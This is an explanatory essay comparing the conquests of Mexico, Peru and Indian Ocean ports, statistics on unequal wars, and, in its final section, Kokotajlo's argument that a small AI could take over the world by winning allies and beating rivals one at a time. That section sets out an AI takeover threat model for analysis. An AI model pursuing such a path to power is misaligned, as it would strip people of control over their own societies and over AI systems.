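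The figures for the allies come largely from Cortés's letters to the king. He assigned more than 75,000 local warriors to the three divisions that began the siege. He wrote of more than 80,000 on a single causeway (*Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*, Fitch 2004) and more than 150,000 on one later day (*Cortes Tries to Take Tenochtitlan*, Fitch 2004). Nobody had counted them, and HistoryNet warns that the conquistadors exaggerated both their deeds and their obstacles in the hope of rewards. But if Cortés wanted the credit for himself, he had little reason to invent allies, although he might have wanted to show the king how many new subjects he had won. HistoryNet estimates that the Spaniards were no more than 1 per cent of the attackers, which fits the calculation above.

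The high figures for the defenders are much harder to believe. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives a range of 100,000 to 300,000 warriors, but the city probably had no more than about 200,000 inhabitants, and some scholars think it had far fewer. If a quarter of those 200,000 were men of fighting age, the city could have raised 50,000 warriors. Other towns sent help, but many of them changed sides before the end. The attackers therefore probably outnumbered the Mexica, perhaps by two to one.

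Counts of warriors also leave out the people who fed and equipped them. Cortés had thirteen small warships, called brigantines, built for use on the lake. The American Historical Association's *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* explains that Tlaxcalans carried them overland in pieces. More than 8,000 local people, about nine for every Spaniard in Cortés's army, then worked every day for fifty days to dig the canal that took the ships to the water.

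### Pizarro in Peru, from 1532

The Inca Empire ran along the Andes from what is now southern Colombia to Chile. Pizarro had 260 men on its coast in 1532, 62 of them on horseback, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*. He left some at a new settlement and marched inland with the rest to the town of Cajamarca.

The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a war over the throne. An army of perhaps 40,000 to 80,000 men was camped with him outside the town. On 16 November he came to meet Pizarro in the main square with several thousand attendants, few of them armed for battle. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* describes how 168 Spaniards ambushed them, massacred his guards and took him prisoner.

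Atahualpa paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro had him killed anyway in July 1533, after more Spaniards had arrived. That November, Pizarro took the capital, Cuzco, with help from Incas who had opposed Atahualpa. He then ruled through Manco Inca, another of Atahualpa's brothers. In 1536 Manco escaped and besieged Cuzco with tens of thousands of men. Fewer than 200 Spaniards and a larger number of local allies held the city until Manco gave up the following year.

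World History Encyclopedia, introducing a book by Kim MacQuarrie, says 167 Spaniards conquered an empire of 10 million people. That is a ratio of about 1 to 60,000. It also says the Spaniards' enemies outnumbered them by 200 to 1, which would mean about 33,000 opponents. The second ratio much better reflects the danger they faced at Cajamarca, but neither describes the whole conquest, because both leave out the local people who joined the Spaniards later.

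Lakeman (2025) notes in *Conquest of the Incas* that about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled 8 to 10 million people, roughly the same proportion as the Spaniards in the army at Tenochtitlan. Most of their subjects belonged to nations the Incas had conquered within the previous century. When Pizarro captured Atahualpa, he took over the top of a system in which a small minority already governed.

### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, to 1515

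Portugal had little more than a million people, too few to conquer India, but its king wanted the spice trade. Kokotajlo describes a 1506 plan, which Albuquerque helped draw up, to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean shipping and keep rivals out.

Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In 1507 he forced the king of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, to pay tribute, but several of his captains deserted and he had to leave. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, early in 1510, lost it within months and took it again in November. In 1511, with about 1,200 men, including some Indians, he captured Malacca, which controlled the strait between the Indian Ocean and the seas around China. Portuguese writers, who had every reason to exaggerate, claimed the sultan had 20,000 defenders, about 17 for each attacker.

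Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's progress in saying that he had completed the plan by 1513. That year Albuquerque tried to storm Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed when the scaling ladders broke. He secured Hormuz only in 1515, the year he died.

### Steel, horses, guns and ships

The best-known explanation for European success comes from the scientist Jared Diamond, who wanted to account for it in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) without supposing that Europeans were cleverer. The historian Camilla Townsend summarizes his argument in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). People in the Middle East had protein-rich wild plants, such as wheat and peas, that were worth farming full-time. These crops spread easily east and west across Eurasia, where the climate changes less than it does from north to south. In Mexico, turning a nearly useless wild grass into maize took thousands of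 years of part-time cultivation. Eurasians therefore had settled farming, large populations and specialized crafts for much longer, which eventually gave them steel, guns and ocean-going ships.

Townsend largely accepts this and thinks technology, including printing presses and navigation tools as well as weapons, should be at the centre of the story. In her view, some historians play down the Spaniards' technical advantage for fear of implying that the Mexica were less intelligent, but having less advanced technology does not mean being less intelligent.

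Diamond's theory better explains why Spaniards had steel and ships than why a particular expedition won. It would apply equally to the Spaniards who fled Tenochtitlan in 1520 and to those who captured it in 1521. History News Network makes the related criticism that using guns, germs and steel as a blanket explanation can hide the experiences of particular peoples.

Historians also disagree about which weapons mattered. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, excerpted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), credits the steel sword. Cannons were few and hard to move without roads, gunpowder got damp, and a soldier with an early handgun was lucky to fire once before the enemy reached him. A steel sword was longer and less brittle than the Mexica's weapons, which had blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass. A Spaniard with a steel sword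 could fight for hours and suffer only light wounds. Restall quotes the military historian John Guilmartin, who thought these hand weapons created the conditions in which the Spaniards' other advantages took effect.

*Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), a review of Restall's book by the art historian Samuel Edgerton, accepts Restall's account of the sword but argues that he underrates the horse. Edgerton says that the people of the Americas had no effective defence against a charging lancer, whom he compares to a tank. He also objects to Restall's description of the conquistadors as civilians without military training, because many came from a part of Spain where young men grew up riding and using swords.

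HistoryNet gives more credit to crossbows and small cannon. Obsidian edges were sharper than steel, and Tlaxcalan warriors reportedly beheaded two horses in one battle, each with a single blow. The Spaniards survived in 1519 largely by shooting at attackers before they got close. Armies in the region tried to keep an unbroken front line, and Spanish fire could open gaps in it. A few hundred Spaniards could not exploit those gaps, but thousands of their later Tlaxcalan allies could rush through and attack the enemy from the side.

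These views conflict less than they seem, because the weapons suited different places. Horses were devastating in the square at Cajamarca, but in Tenochtitlan the defenders covered the main square and several streets with large stones so that horses could not charge. Brigantines mattered more there. On their first day they smashed through a fleet of about 500 canoes, and afterwards they protected the men on the causeways, which Cortés said he could not have taken without them. In Peru, ships brought men and supplies but played no part in the main battles.

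Swords and horses gave the Portuguese little advantage in the Indian Ocean, because their opponents had both. Some opponents also had more cannon. Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat but not dramatically better. The ships seem to have been the biggest advantage. A fleet with heavy guns could choose which port to attack, bombard it from the water and leave if the assault failed, as the assault on Aden did.

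Weapons alone did not win any of these wars. Cortés already had steel, horses and guns when Tlaxcala came close to destroying him in 1519, and he had more of all three when the Mexica drove him out. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Restall goes further and calls explaining everything by weapons a modern version of the old myth of European superiority. This may accurately describe why some people like the explanation, but unlike the defeats, it is not evidence against it.

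### Allies and civil wars

The Mexican historian Federico Navarrete goes furthest in crediting the victory to Cortés's Indigenous allies. In *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan* (2021), he calls the fall of Tenochtitlan the result of a Mesoamerican war, which the allies decided by raising warriors and feeding them. He thinks Cortés could not have commanded rulers who were much richer and more powerful than he was and who supplied his food. Cortés learned everything he knew about local politics from local people, through the interpreter Malintzin.

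The allies had their own reasons for fighting. Tlaxcala wanted to end a bloody rivalry. The people of Chalco wanted to be free of the Mexica, who had conquered them about fifty years earlier. Texcoco, one of the two cities that had shared tribute with Tenochtitlan, saw a chance to increase its power. Navarrete suspects they all agreed only on defeating the Mexica.

According to Navarrete, Cortés wanted to attack Tenochtitlan directly after his defeat in 1520, but his allies persuaded or forced him to spend months capturing the places that paid tribute to the city. Navarrete credits this interpretation to another historian, Carlos Brokmann. The captures brought the allies new partners and let them install friendly rulers, but also broke up the tribute system that Cortés had hoped to take over. Brokmann (2020) sees control of the towns and routes around the lake as the key to the whole campaign,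 because whoever held them could concentrate troops and supplies.

Cortés did have some authority. Just before the siege, the Tlaxcalan general Xicotencatl left the army and went home, and Cortés had him hanged. But he first told the rulers of Tlaxcala what the general had done, and their law also punished desertion with death. Other allies left and returned as the fighting changed. Several lake towns, including Xochimilco, went over to the Mexica early in the siege. *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies* (Fitch, 2004) gives Cortés's account of how the people of Xochimilco returned and asked him to forgive the delay.

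In Peru the divisions were among the Incas themselves. Sheppard explains in *The Inca Civil War* that Huáscar, the elder son, had inherited the throne in Cuzco while Atahualpa was in the north with the army. The war between them left many nobles in Cuzco ready to welcome anyone who would remove Atahualpa's generals. The Cañari, a people from what is now Ecuador whom Atahualpa had treated brutally, also fought for the Spaniards.

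Portuguese success also depended on local help. The ruler of Cochin, in southern India, gave them a base because he wanted protection from a stronger neighbour. A Hindu privateer named Timoji urged Albuquerque to attack Goa and joined him with his own men.

In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. He rejects the view, held by many scholars, that constant warfare at home gave Europeans the drilled musketeers and large state armies that let them conquer the world, because the expeditions had neither. This is a strong objection to that view, but it does not affect Restall's argument about swords, which a small band of adventurers could carry. Deference fits Albuquerque only partly, since he left the great powers of the Indian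 interior alone but took Goa and Malacca by force.

At Cajamarca, 168 Spaniards captured Atahualpa with hardly any local warriors beside them, so allies explain little about that victory. Allies alone also cannot explain why the Aztecs fell in 1521, because Tlaxcala had hated the Aztecs for decades and was still losing until the Spaniards came. The coalition won because the Spaniards, who made up only about 1 per cent of it, added something the others lacked.

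### Disease

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, probably with the force that came to arrest Cortés. It spread to Tenochtitlan that autumn, after the Mexica had driven the Spaniards out. It came too late to affect Tlaxcala's decision to ally with the Spaniards or the capture of Moctezuma, but it did great damage before the siege. It killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac, who had ruled for about eighty days. Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521* says that 40 per cent of Mexico's people died within a year, though nobody has reliable figures.

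Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well, including Maxixcatl of Tlaxcala. Few Spaniards died of it, because most had survived it as children. The epidemic therefore weakened both armies but made the Spaniards relatively more important. Cortés also helped choose successors to several of the dead rulers, which gave him allies among the new ones.

The effects of disease and the siege are hard to separate. In the American Historical Association's *Cortes Begs Mexicas to Surrender*, Cortés writes that more than 50,000 people in the city had died from drinking salt water, hunger or pestilence. His men had cut the aqueduct and blocked the food supply, so many of the dead might have survived an epidemic in peacetime.

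In Peru, an epidemic may have helped the Spaniards before they arrived. Atahualpa's father, Huayna Capac, died around 1527, and many historians think smallpox had spread south ahead of Pizarro and killed him. If so, the disease set off the war between his sons. But the descriptions of his illness are vague and were written long afterward, so he may have died of something else. Disease does not explain how Pizarro's men won at Cajamarca, where Atahualpa still had a large and victorious army.

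Disease did not help Albuquerque, since people around the Indian Ocean had lived with smallpox for many centuries and tropical fevers killed the Portuguese in large numbers. His career shows that a small European force could take important cities from people who had the same immunity and much the same weapons, but he never tried to take over an empire. Sharman thinks this difference between the continents is significant, since Europeans won large territories early only in the Americas. According to StrategyPage's review of his book, he considers disease more decisive there than military superiority.

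Restall names disease, divisions among the local peoples and steel as the three main causes, and thinks the Spaniards would probably have failed if any one had been missing. Steel kept the Spaniards alive until allies could rescue them, and epidemics disrupted the defence. This explanation fits Mexico very well, and it fits Peru if an epidemic did start the civil war there. It does not fit the Indian Ocean, where the Portuguese had only one of the three.

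### Experience of conquest, and captured rulers

Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors combined better technology with greater cunning, which he attributes to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and the larger Caribbean islands, and the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done to Moctezuma, but Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico. Diamond similarly argues that writing let Spaniards learn from events on another continent, while the Incas had no written reports of earlier invasions.

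This explains a lot about Cajamarca, where Atahualpa walked into a trap that news from Mexico might have warned him about. It explains much less about Mexico, where Cortés badly misjudged the Tlaxcalans because his easy victories on the coast had been over poorly trained opponents. His methods were also familiar to his enemies. Rinke, in *Conquistadors and Aztecs*, says that the Mexica had built their own empire in a similar way, by exploiting local quarrels and using troops from newly conquered places. In Asia, rulers had been hearing about the Portuguese since 1498.

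Townsend thinks the Mexica quickly understood that the real problem was the Spaniards' technology, and rejects the popular story that they took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl returning from the east and were paralysed by awe. Cortés never wrote that anyone mistook him for a god, and no evidence from before the conquest mentions a prophecy of the god's return. The complete story first appears in a work that a Spanish friar and his Mexica students compiled decades later. The students came from the families of priests and nobles who had failed to foresee the invasion, so they had a reason to say that their elders had seen it coming and been helpless.

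Capturing the ruler worked far better in Peru than in Mexico. Atahualpa's generals held back for months because they feared the Spaniards would kill him, and he ordered his subjects to deliver the ransom. The empire had just fought a war over who should be its only ruler, and its officials were used to obeying one man. In Tenochtitlan, holding Moctezuma may have kept the city quiet for half a year, but after the massacre the Mexica chose Cuitláhuac in his place and attacked. When Cuitláhuac died, they chose Cuauhtémoc, who fought to the end. Historians doubt parts of Cortés's account of the captivity, and Navarrete thinks Moctezuma probably never surrendered his kingdom.

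Albuquerque did not rely on this method. At Malacca the sultan escaped and kept fighting from other towns, but the Portuguese held the port. At Hormuz he left the king on his throne and made him a vassal.

### How much did the conquerors control?

None of the three conquests gave the Europeans firm control over everything they claimed. In Mexico, Fitch says, the Spaniards needed the rest of the sixteenth century to conquer what became the colony of New Spain. They governed largely through local nobles, and many communities kept their own leaders and much of their old way of life. Rinke writes that the conquest was never complete, and that histories written by speakers of Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, continue past 1521 as though little had changed.

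Some historians therefore speak of a conquest by indigenous peoples who used a few Spaniards. Rinke thinks this goes too far, because it cannot explain why the region then spent three hundred years in a Spanish empire. The indigenous allies had expected the usual outcome of a war, a new ruling family and a new division of tribute. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards later broke their agreements with these allies. They could do this partly because ships kept bringing more Spaniards, while further epidemics killed most of the people who might have resisted. Epidemics may have helped the Spaniards more in keeping power than in gaining it. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* cites estimates that the indigenous population of North America fell by as much as 90 per cent, largely through disease.

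The Maya of southern Mexico and Central America were harder to conquer because they had no single capital to capture. The Spaniards' first attempts to take Yucatán failed, and they founded Mérida there only in 1542. Even then, Rinke says, the Maya of Yucatán essentially governed themselves. The last independent Maya kingdom, on a lake island in what is now Guatemala, held out until 1697, almost 180 years after Cortés landed.

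In Peru, the Incas learned to beat horsemen in narrow valleys, and Manco Inca destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements during his rising. After his siege of Cuzco failed, he withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where he and his sons kept a small independent state for about 35 years. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves and killed Pizarro in 1541. They captured Vilcabamba and executed its last ruler, Túpac Amaru, in 1572, forty years after the ambush at Cajamarca.

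Portuguese power in Asia rarely reached far beyond the harbours. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans there held at best some coastal ports until well into the eighteenth century, often because a local ruler allowed it. Merchants soon found ways around the Portuguese blockade, and by the mid-sixteenth century they were again shipping large amounts of spice through the Red Sea, which Albuquerque had failed to close. The Portuguese lost Hormuz in 1622 and Malacca in 1641. They kept Goa until 1961 but never ruled more than a small part of India.

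## How often does the better-armed side win?

Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque won with small forces, better equipment and a great deal of local help. Their victories show that such conquests are possible, but three cases cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Estimating that requires a *base rate*, the share of all comparable cases, including failures, in which an outcome occurs.

### The expeditions nobody remembers

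A list of conquests drawn up from memory consists mostly of successes, because the successes changed the map. The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 200 small expeditions set out over a century to conquer much larger states:

| Invented example | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Better armed than the defenders | 10 | 90 |
| No better armed | 2 | 98 |

Someone who remembered only the 12 successes in this invented world would know that ten of them had better weapons, but couldn't work out how often better-armed expeditions succeeded. Better weapons made success five times as likely, but better-armed expeditions still failed nine times out of ten. If 88 of those 90 failures had never set out, the list of successes would be the same, but the success rate for better-armed expeditions would be 10 out of 12.

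Failures from the same period are easy to find. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that tried to arrest Cortés in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Four of them reached Mexico City eight years later. Hernando de Soto, who had been at Cajamarca with Pizarro, took about 600 men to Florida in 1539. He died during the expedition, about half his men survived, and they conquered nothing. Both leaders had steel, horses, guns and experience, but neither found an empire with a capital and a ruler to seize. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his three conquerors for their success, but a base rate for success would have to include men like Narváez and de Soto.

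### Seven contrasting cases

Later wars went both ways. The figures in the table are rough, especially for the larger armies.

| Case | Better-armed side | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plassey, 1757 | 3,000 troops of the British East India Company | 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal | The Company won |
| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 British and colonial troops | 20,000 Zulus | The Zulus overran the camp |
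| Adwa, 1896 | 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops | 100,000 Ethiopians | Ethiopia stayed independent |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops | 50,000 followers of Sudan's ruler, the Khalifa | The Khalifa's army collapsed |
| Afghanistan, 2001–2021 | Up to 130,000 foreign troops, plus the Afghan army | Tens of thousands of Taliban | The Taliban regained power |

The Company won at Plassey against an army 17 times the size of its own, but most of that army stayed out of the fighting. The Company's commander, Robert Clive, had secretly agreed to put one of the enemy generals, Mir Jafar, on the throne of Bengal, and Mir Jafar and other plotters held their troops back. The Company lost about 20 men. Its guns helped, but they probably would not have been enough if the whole enemy army had been willing to fight.

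Firepower did decide Omdurman. The Khalifa's men charged across open ground in daylight towards artillery, machine guns and modern rifles. About 11,000 of them died, compared with fewer than 50 on the other side.

The British at Isandlwana also had modern rifles, but they had split their army and not fortified the camp. The Zulus killed more than 1,300 of them. That same night, about 150 men with the same rifles held the nearby post of Rorke's Drift against 3,000 or more Zulus, from behind walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes. Britain then sent reinforcements and won the war within six months. How often the better-armed side wins therefore depends partly on whether one counts battles or wars.

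At Adwa the gap in weapons was narrower. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying modern rifles, some of them from Italy. The Italian brigades also lost contact with each other during a night march. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and took the capital in seven months.

The Mapuche of southern Chile held out much longer. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553, and in a rising that began in 1598, they drove the Spaniards out of almost everything south of the Biobío river. European diseases killed many of them too, but they had no single ruler for the Spaniards to capture, and within a few decades they were fighting on horseback. They kept most of their land until the Chilean army occupied it between 1861 and 1883.

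Japan avoided conquest by buying and copying foreign technology. When four American warships arrived in 1853, the government had nothing to match them, and it signed a treaty the next year without a fight. After 1868 a new government hired foreign instructors, bought ships and guns, and introduced conscription, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia. The Americans had wanted ports and trade rather than territory, so nobody knows whether Japan could have resisted an invasion in the 1850s.

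In Afghanistan, American aircraft and local allies overthrew the Taliban in about two months in 2001. Holding the country was much harder, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021 while the last American troops were leaving.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

These cases are famous too, so they cannot supply a base rate either. Political scientists have tried to get closer to one by counting every war above a certain size. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars since 1800 between very unequal sides. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because powerful states have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as unequal if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

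The threshold is less extreme than it sounds. A country just reaches it with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers, because 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10, and half of that is 5. Many of the wars were far more lopsided. In Vietnam, the United States and its allies had an advantage of about 53 to 1.

The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, and its share rose over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013), a reading note on Arreguín-Toft's later book, gives the figures by half-century:

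| Period | Unequal wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, because a great power that cannot beat a small one has usually failed to get what it wanted. The 51 per cent therefore includes wars in which the weaker side did not defeat its enemy.

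Lindley and Schildkraut found a similar trend for the side that starts a war, which won more than 70 per cent of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945. Attackers are not always stronger, so the two trends are not the same, but conquest seems to have become harder.

### Why the weaker side wins

Arreguín-Toft explains the results by the strategies the two sides used. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces or stop them taking territory. An indirect strategy aims to break the enemy's will, and includes guerrilla warfare by the weaker side and attacks on civilians by the stronger. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars. When they used opposite kinds, the weaker side won 63 per cent, and the wars lasted nearly five years on average, compared with less than three. Powerful countries expect to win quickly,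 so they lose patience with a long war.

But the theory explains only a small part of the trend. Wars with opposite strategies rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in the first half-century to 22.2 per cent in the last. If the weaker side had won 63 per cent of these wars and 24 per cent of the others throughout, its overall share of victories would have risen from about 26 per cent to about 33 per cent. It actually rose from 12 to 51 per cent. Something else must also have changed, and Arreguín-Toft mentions two possible causes, the spread of modern small arms and the rise of nationalism. The classification of strategies is another weakness. He made it by reading the history of each war, so he knew who had won, which could have influenced his judgement in doubtful cases.

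The political scientist Andrew Mack argued earlier that strong countries lose small wars because they have less at stake. Arreguín-Toft objects that great powers often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as the United States did in Vietnam. But Mack was surely right that the United States could survive losing. Blak and Black, a blog, summarizes research by Sullivan in which the stronger nation kept its military superiority in every conflict, but withdrew or settled for a stalemate in nearly two out of five. North Vietnam won without occupying any American territory, by outlasting an army that could go home.

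Guerrillas also depend on restraint, because they leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach. In 1900 the Boer commanders in South Africa were closely divided over whether to surrender, and trust in British decency tipped them towards fighting on. The British put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost. Russia defeated the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus in 1859 after felling much of the Chechen forest that had hidden their fighters. Arreguín-Toft therefore expects a strong attacker that ignores the laws of war to beat guerrillas. The high success rate of weak defenders since 1950 may not hold against an enemy willing to kill everyone.

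### Machines and how armies use them

Modern equipment may even make some wars harder to win. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and measured how mechanized each government's army was by the number of soldiers per vehicle. Governments with more mechanized armies were more likely to lose. Lyall and Wilson argue that this is because nineteenth-century armies lived among the local people and got their food from them, so they learned to tell insurgents from civilians. Soldiers who drive out from a base in armoured vehicles learn much less, and may punish the wrong people.

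The effect of vehicles is hard to isolate because armies became mechanized after the First World War, when nationalism and foreign aid to rebels were also growing. Lyall and Wilson tried to get around this by comparing two American divisions in Iraq. A later study, described in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, used many more units. Its two researchers took advantage of the regular replacement of American and British units in Iraq, which brought in differently equipped troops. They concluded that the number of vehicles is too simple a measure, and that how commanders use their forces also matters.

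Stephen Biddle makes a similar argument about conventional battles in his book *Military Power* (2004). Since about 1900, firepower has been so deadly that soldiers who advance together in the open are likely to die. Armies that survive use cover, spread out, and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Biddle calls the full set of methods the "modern system" and thinks it matters more than numbers or equipment. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, he tested this on three operations that seemed to favour the rival explanations: a German breakthrough in 1918, a failed British one in Normandy in 1944, and the 1991 Gulf War. He then tested it with statistics and computer simulations.

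The Gulf War shows how badly people can predict a result by counting weapons. Most forecasts of American losses were more than ten times too high. The Iraqis had modern tanks but used them poorly. The Americans had better tanks and used them well, so it is hard to tell from this war which advantage mattered more.

Biddle also found that the usual measures of national power predict the winner no better than a coin toss. But *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compares wealth, democracy and military capability as explanations for victory in wars between states, and finds that relative military capability is the most powerful and consistent. Records of several hundred battles fought from 1898 to 1987 also show that, soldier for soldier, armies from more developed economies regularly fought better than their poorer opponents.

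Part of the disagreement may arise because lists of wars leave out cases where one side gave in without fighting. States that expect to lose badly often do this, as Japan did in 1854, so the recorded wars are disproportionately those in which both sides thought they had a chance. Lists of wars therefore make superior strength look less useful than it is. Lists of famous conquests, on the other hand, make small expeditions look more successful than they were.

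### What the figures leave out

None of these studies measures quite the kind of advantage Cortés had. Arreguín-Toft defines the "strong" side as the one with more people and more soldiers. By that standard, Cortés's expedition was far weaker than its opponent, and his victory would count as an upset. In most of the upsets in the data, a weaker defender resisted a stronger invader. Only 11 of the wars began with an attack by the weaker side. Guerrilla victories are therefore poor evidence that a small invader can succeed, and they don't show that better weapons are useless.

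Wealth and army size are also poor substitutes for a measure of weapons. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each country adopted 29 kinds of weapon between 1816 and 2023, from flintlock muskets to armed drones. A country's level of arms technology was only moderately correlated with its material resources. The paper's data are a big improvement for this question, but they leave out warships, which were Albuquerque's main advantage, and military organization, which Biddle thinks is decisive. They also begin three centuries too late to cover the conquistadors.

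Data sets of wars also handle very small and very long conflicts poorly. Arreguín-Toft included only conflicts that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which would exclude a victory with as few deaths as Plassey even if it had happened later. The Modern War Institute's *Uncovering the Hidden Logic of War* notes that three leading data sets treat the two decades of war in Afghanistan as a single observation, which combines the quick success of 2001 and the collapse of 2021 into one result.

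Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often small, better-armed forces succeed when they attack much larger societies. The failures in Florida suggest the rate was well below 100 per cent even for experienced conquistadors, and the statistics on unequal wars cannot narrow it much further.

### When better weapons decided the outcome

The individual cases suggest when better technology is most likely to decide a war. These conditions are reasonable guesses rather than tested results, because they come from a handful of well-known wars.

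Surprise helps most at the beginning, so a side that depends on it has to win before the enemy learns to respond. Atahualpa had never faced a cavalry charge when the Spanish attacked him at Cajamarca, but within a few years Inca commanders were trapping Spanish horsemen in narrow valleys.

How long a weapon's advantage lasts depends on how long the enemy needs to copy it. Prussia's breech-loading rifle could fire three to five times as fast as the muzzle-loaders of its day, and a soldier could reload it lying down. Prussia used it to beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. According to Hariri and Wingender, only a few states still lacked such rifles by 1870. Austria had lost its war in seven weeks, before it could adopt them, whereas the Mapuche had decades to learn to ride and Menelik had years to buy rifles.

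Expensive weapons spread more slowly. Some countries still had no tanks or jet fighters fifty years after others first adopted them. Copying does not guarantee victory either. The rulers of Mysore, in southern India, built up European-style infantry and artillery but still lost their kingdom to the East India Company and its Indian allies in 1799.

A small advantage counts for more against a divided opponent. At Plassey, as in Mexico and Peru, much of the larger side stayed out of the fight or joined the invader. Lyall's later book *Divided Armies* tests whether armies fight worse when their state has mistreated some of the ethnic groups its soldiers come from. Lawfare reports that it uses data he collected on 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, and PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, calls the tests impressive. Soldiers from such groups have more reason to desert or change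 sides, and the rest of the army has less reason to trust them. A better-armed invader gives the mistreated groups an opportunity, much as Cortés did for the Tlaxcalans.

A limited aim also makes success easier. The Americans who sailed to Japan got their treaty because they asked for something the Japanese government could grant and still survive. Albuquerque took ports and left the interior alone. In Afghanistan, the United States overthrew a government in two months but could not secure its replacement in twenty years, although American technology improved throughout.

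Hardly any of this applied at Omdurman. The Khalifa's army had been fighting British and Egyptian troops since the 1880s and had captured thousands of their rifles and some of their artillery, and the invaders aimed to conquer a whole country. But the gap in firepower was so wide that a frontal attack was hopeless, and the Khalifa ordered one anyway. Even so, the winning general, Herbert Kitchener, brought far more than a few hundred adventurers. He spent more than two years advancing up the Nile and built a railway across the desert to supply his army, which had about twice as many Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers as British ones.

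## What does the comparison with conquest show about AI?

Kitchener had 26,000 troops and a railway, so he is a poor model for an AI that would start with almost nothing. Writers on AI prefer the example of Cortés, who landed with about 500 men. Reasoning from Cortés to a computer program is an argument by analogy, and philosophers have developed some ways to tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones.

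### How an argument by analogy works

To argue by analogy is to conclude that two things that are alike in some ways are also alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who in 1785 thought it reasonable to suppose that the other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The similarities were real, but a planet can have all of them and be lifeless.

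In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter tests for such comparisons. The similarities must help cause the outcome in the known case, and the other case must not lack anything essential to that cause. Treating heat as a fluid once helped physicists a great deal, but Hesse thought the comparison became unacceptable after they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

The philosopher Paul Bartha holds that a person arguing by analogy must first explain what produced the outcome in the known case. A critic then looks for a *disanalogy*, a difference between the two cases that bears on the conclusion. Cortés's sword matters a lot here if swords are part of the reason he won, while the fact that he spoke Spanish hardly matters.

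### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 essay against the claim that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk he gave that June, he says the claim rests on the idea that an AI would probably first appear in a laboratory, with little money and no army, and so would need godlike intelligence or technology to overpower the rest of the world. In one version, an AI takes over North Korea and designs better drones and rockets, but the United States and China crush it together.

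His case against this claim has five steps:

1. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque each had a tiny fraction of the people and wealth of the states they attacked.
2. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but not enormously better.
3. They won anyway, within a few years, although they knew little about the places they were invading and kept quarrelling among themselves.
4. An AI could have a similar lead over people, or over other AIs.
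5. It is therefore less implausible than many people think that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances.

The causal link Hesse and Bartha ask for is mostly diplomacy. In Kokotajlo's model, a conqueror gets people to obey by seeming to be the ruler everyone else will end up obeying, and by beating rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. A force of 500 that doubled with each victory would pass 5 million after 14 victories.

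After the talk, someone asked why no empire had ever covered the whole world if conquest makes further conquest easier. Kokotajlo replied that a larger empire is harder to hold together, because messages have further to travel and its people have less in common. Another participant said that large premodern empires seem to have stopped growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol Empire, which reached about 110 million, soon split up. Slow messages would be much less of a problem for an AI than they were for the Mongols.

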